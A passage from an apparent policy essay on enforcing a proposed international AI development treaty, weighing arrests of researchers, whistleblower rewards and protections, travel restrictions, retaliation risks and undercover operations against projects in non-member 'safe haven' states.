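Colleagues also sometimes travel together. If all 50 went abroad only as a group, and police caught either everyone or no one, the expected number of arrests would still be 2.6, but the chance of any arrest would be only 5 percent. Police might prefer this, because catching 20 researchers at one conference could seriously delay a project, whereas police catching them one at a time would be unlikely to get past the first. Arresting the group would require secret charges against all 20 and a host country whose own law makes their work a crime.

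One arrest could still produce valuable information. An engineer may know how large the training run is, when it should finish, who supplied the chips and what the model can already do. He might cooperate in return for a lighter sentence, and his laptop may hold evidence even if he refuses to talk. This evidence could settle whether the developer has broken the limit, which satellite photographs can't. But the training run would continue without him, because his colleagues can keep the machines running.

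### Rewards for insiders

An informant can supply the same information without an arrest, and a secret tip doesn't warn the rest of the team. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) ranks whistleblower programmes among the most effective ways to catch developers who spread their training over many small sites. Rahman calculates that two clusters of 16 H100 chips each, costing $1.6 million in total, could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations within two years. Neither cluster would be large enough to need monitoring under MIRI's draft treaty, and satellites wouldn't spot them.

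Rahman also points out that a project is more likely to be detected the longer it runs. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people know about a project and each has a 1 percent chance per year of informing on it. The chance of at least one tip is 39 percent after three months and 98 percent after two years. If only five people know, the chance is still below 10 percent after two years. Informants are therefore most likely to come from large projects, which outsiders can often see already. Informants can explain what is happening inside those projects, but they are a less reliable way to find the small ones that worry Rahman.

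The draft treaty's article on whistleblowers covers employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, as well as relatives and close associates who are at risk. Members must prevent retaliation, disregard any confidentiality agreement that would forbid the disclosure, provide secure channels for tips, and offer asylum and safe transit to informants and their families. The American reward offers exclude officials. Including them is an improvement, because officials in a ministry that protects an AI project will know a good deal about it.

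The article doesn't promise payment. Scher and colleagues mention it as an option but warn that it could look like paying people to betray their countries. In his later paper, Scher puts whistleblowers first among eight ways of detecting or discouraging secret projects. He recommends the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme as a model. It gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

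This model depends on the company paying its fine, which the SEC can then share out. A developer under state protection in a safe haven would ignore a foreign fine, so there would be nothing to take a 30 percent share of. The coalition would have to promise a fixed sum, as the State Department does for ransomware leaders, or use the developer's assets abroad if it had any. The sum might need to be large, and Beri and Baker suggest going above the SEC's percentages because AI staff could be giving up unusually well-paid careers. The State Department's maximum reward of $25 million in organised crime cases is a quarter of the signing bonuses Altman described, though it would be a huge sum for a technician or a supplier's driver.

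The coalition would also need people to check the tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 informants. Most false tips to a financial regulator just waste time, but under MIRI's draft, a convincing false report that someone was about to build superintelligence could help justify sabotage or an air strike. A hostile government might plant one for that reason.

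### Informing on a project the state protects

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Their findings come mostly from the United States, where informants have some legal protection.

| Finding from the 30 cases | Would it hold in a haven? |
|---|---|
| At least 26 acted partly for moral reasons | Probably, among staff who think the project is dangerous |
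| Money was a motive for 8 | Yes, if the informant can collect it and spend it safely |
| Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal | The retaliation would probably be worse, and could include prison |
| Half first reported the problem inside their own organisation | They would be exposing themselves before anyone abroad could help |
| Only 4 sought anonymity | Nearly everyone would need it |

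The moral motive is the most encouraging finding for a coalition. An engineer who thinks his employer's model could kill his family has a much stronger reason to speak than a LockBit affiliate who informs mainly for money or revenge. Money may also matter more than the table suggests, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

The evidence on anonymity is less encouraging. All four people who sought anonymity got it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had leaked American government secrets, later lost it and went to prison. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they are closer to the position of an informant in a safe haven than a dispute with a private employer is, because the state itself was looking for the source.

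The sample also contains only people whose tips succeeded, and most of them are well known. Any such list would leave out an engineer whom the haven caught and tried in secret, as well as colleagues who kept quiet. The study therefore can't show how likely an informant in a haven is to succeed, or how many would try.

As with the ransomware accomplice discussed earlier, getting an informant out of the haven would probably do more than increasing his reward. Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States can give to foreign informants. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 American law that let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. But the haven's border guards can still stop someone who has a visa. A researcher whose wife and children need permission to leave may never see them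 again if he informs.

The treaty's ban on retaliation wouldn't protect an informant inside the haven either, because it binds only members. Scher and colleagues recognise a similar gap in the rules for nuclear inspections, which don't protect an informant from his own government. As with ransomware, the best potential informants are people who already live outside the haven, such as former employees, foreign suppliers and researchers who emigrated early, though their information may be older.

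### Trapping talent inside the haven

Public charges could strengthen a protected developer. A researcher who might have left after two years may stay for life once every coalition country has a warrant for him, and the developer keeps his knowledge. MIRI warns that even a few experts could disproportionately help a non-member's AI projects by moving there. Ten people would be a fifteenth of Luan's 150. A ban that threatens prison might also prompt some researchers to move before it takes effect.

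MIRI wants members to discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries. Advising against travel would be fairly harmless, but members that began refusing permission would be copying China's policy.

A better answer is for the coalition to promise not to prosecute anyone who leaves the project by a certain date and tells investigators what he knows. Some people would escape punishment for serious offences, and others might stay until the last day to collect their pay. But if the aim is to stop the training run, it is more useful for an engineer to go home than to stay because he fears arrest. Secret charges are also less likely than public ones to keep people from leaving, though a researcher who suspects he has been charged may stay anyway.

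Charges and rewards could also matter less as AI does more of the research. Scher expects that by the time a treaty takes effect, AI systems will be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A developer that needed 50 people might then need ten. If each person had a 10 percent chance of being arrested in a year, the chance of at least one arrest in six months would fall from 93 to 41 percent. Fewer people could also inform on the developer.

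### Retaliation, mistaken arrests and lawful research

The haven can also arrest people. China detained two Canadians after Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, and AI researchers from coalition countries would be natural targets for similar retaliation because they also travel to conferences. In June 2026, China detained another foreigner, the American political analyst Min Zin. The United States says China is holding him improperly, while China says he is suspected of breaking its laws. No public information connects the case to AI, but Chong told AFP that it shows how many kinds of people China could stop from leaving. A coalition planning its first arrest would want to warn its own researchers to come home, but the warning could alert the people it hoped to catch.

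Police could also arrest the wrong researcher, as Armenian police may have done with Aleksandr Ermakov. The risk is higher for Chinese names, because different names are often spelled the same in the Latin letters that international papers use. Even with the right person, prosecutors would need employment records or internal messages to prove the case, because an author list doesn't show what each person did or whether they did it after the ban. Most of those records and messages would be in the safe haven.

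Researchers who obey the law could suffer too. MIRI's draft restricts new methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, but it allows work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. The size of an experiment often won't show whether the work is restricted. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and some university departments can afford that many.

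If misjudging the limits could mean prison, cautious researchers would also avoid some permitted work. The draft would create an office to answer their questions about the limits. The office would help much more if its written answers protected researchers from prosecution, in every member country, for work they did before the rules changed.

Undercover operations involve a similar trade-off. Scher suggests that police could pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join one. This would make it harder for a haven to hire abroad, since any offer might come from the police. But researchers would also distrust offers from honest employers, and police might tempt someone into a crime they would never have sought out.
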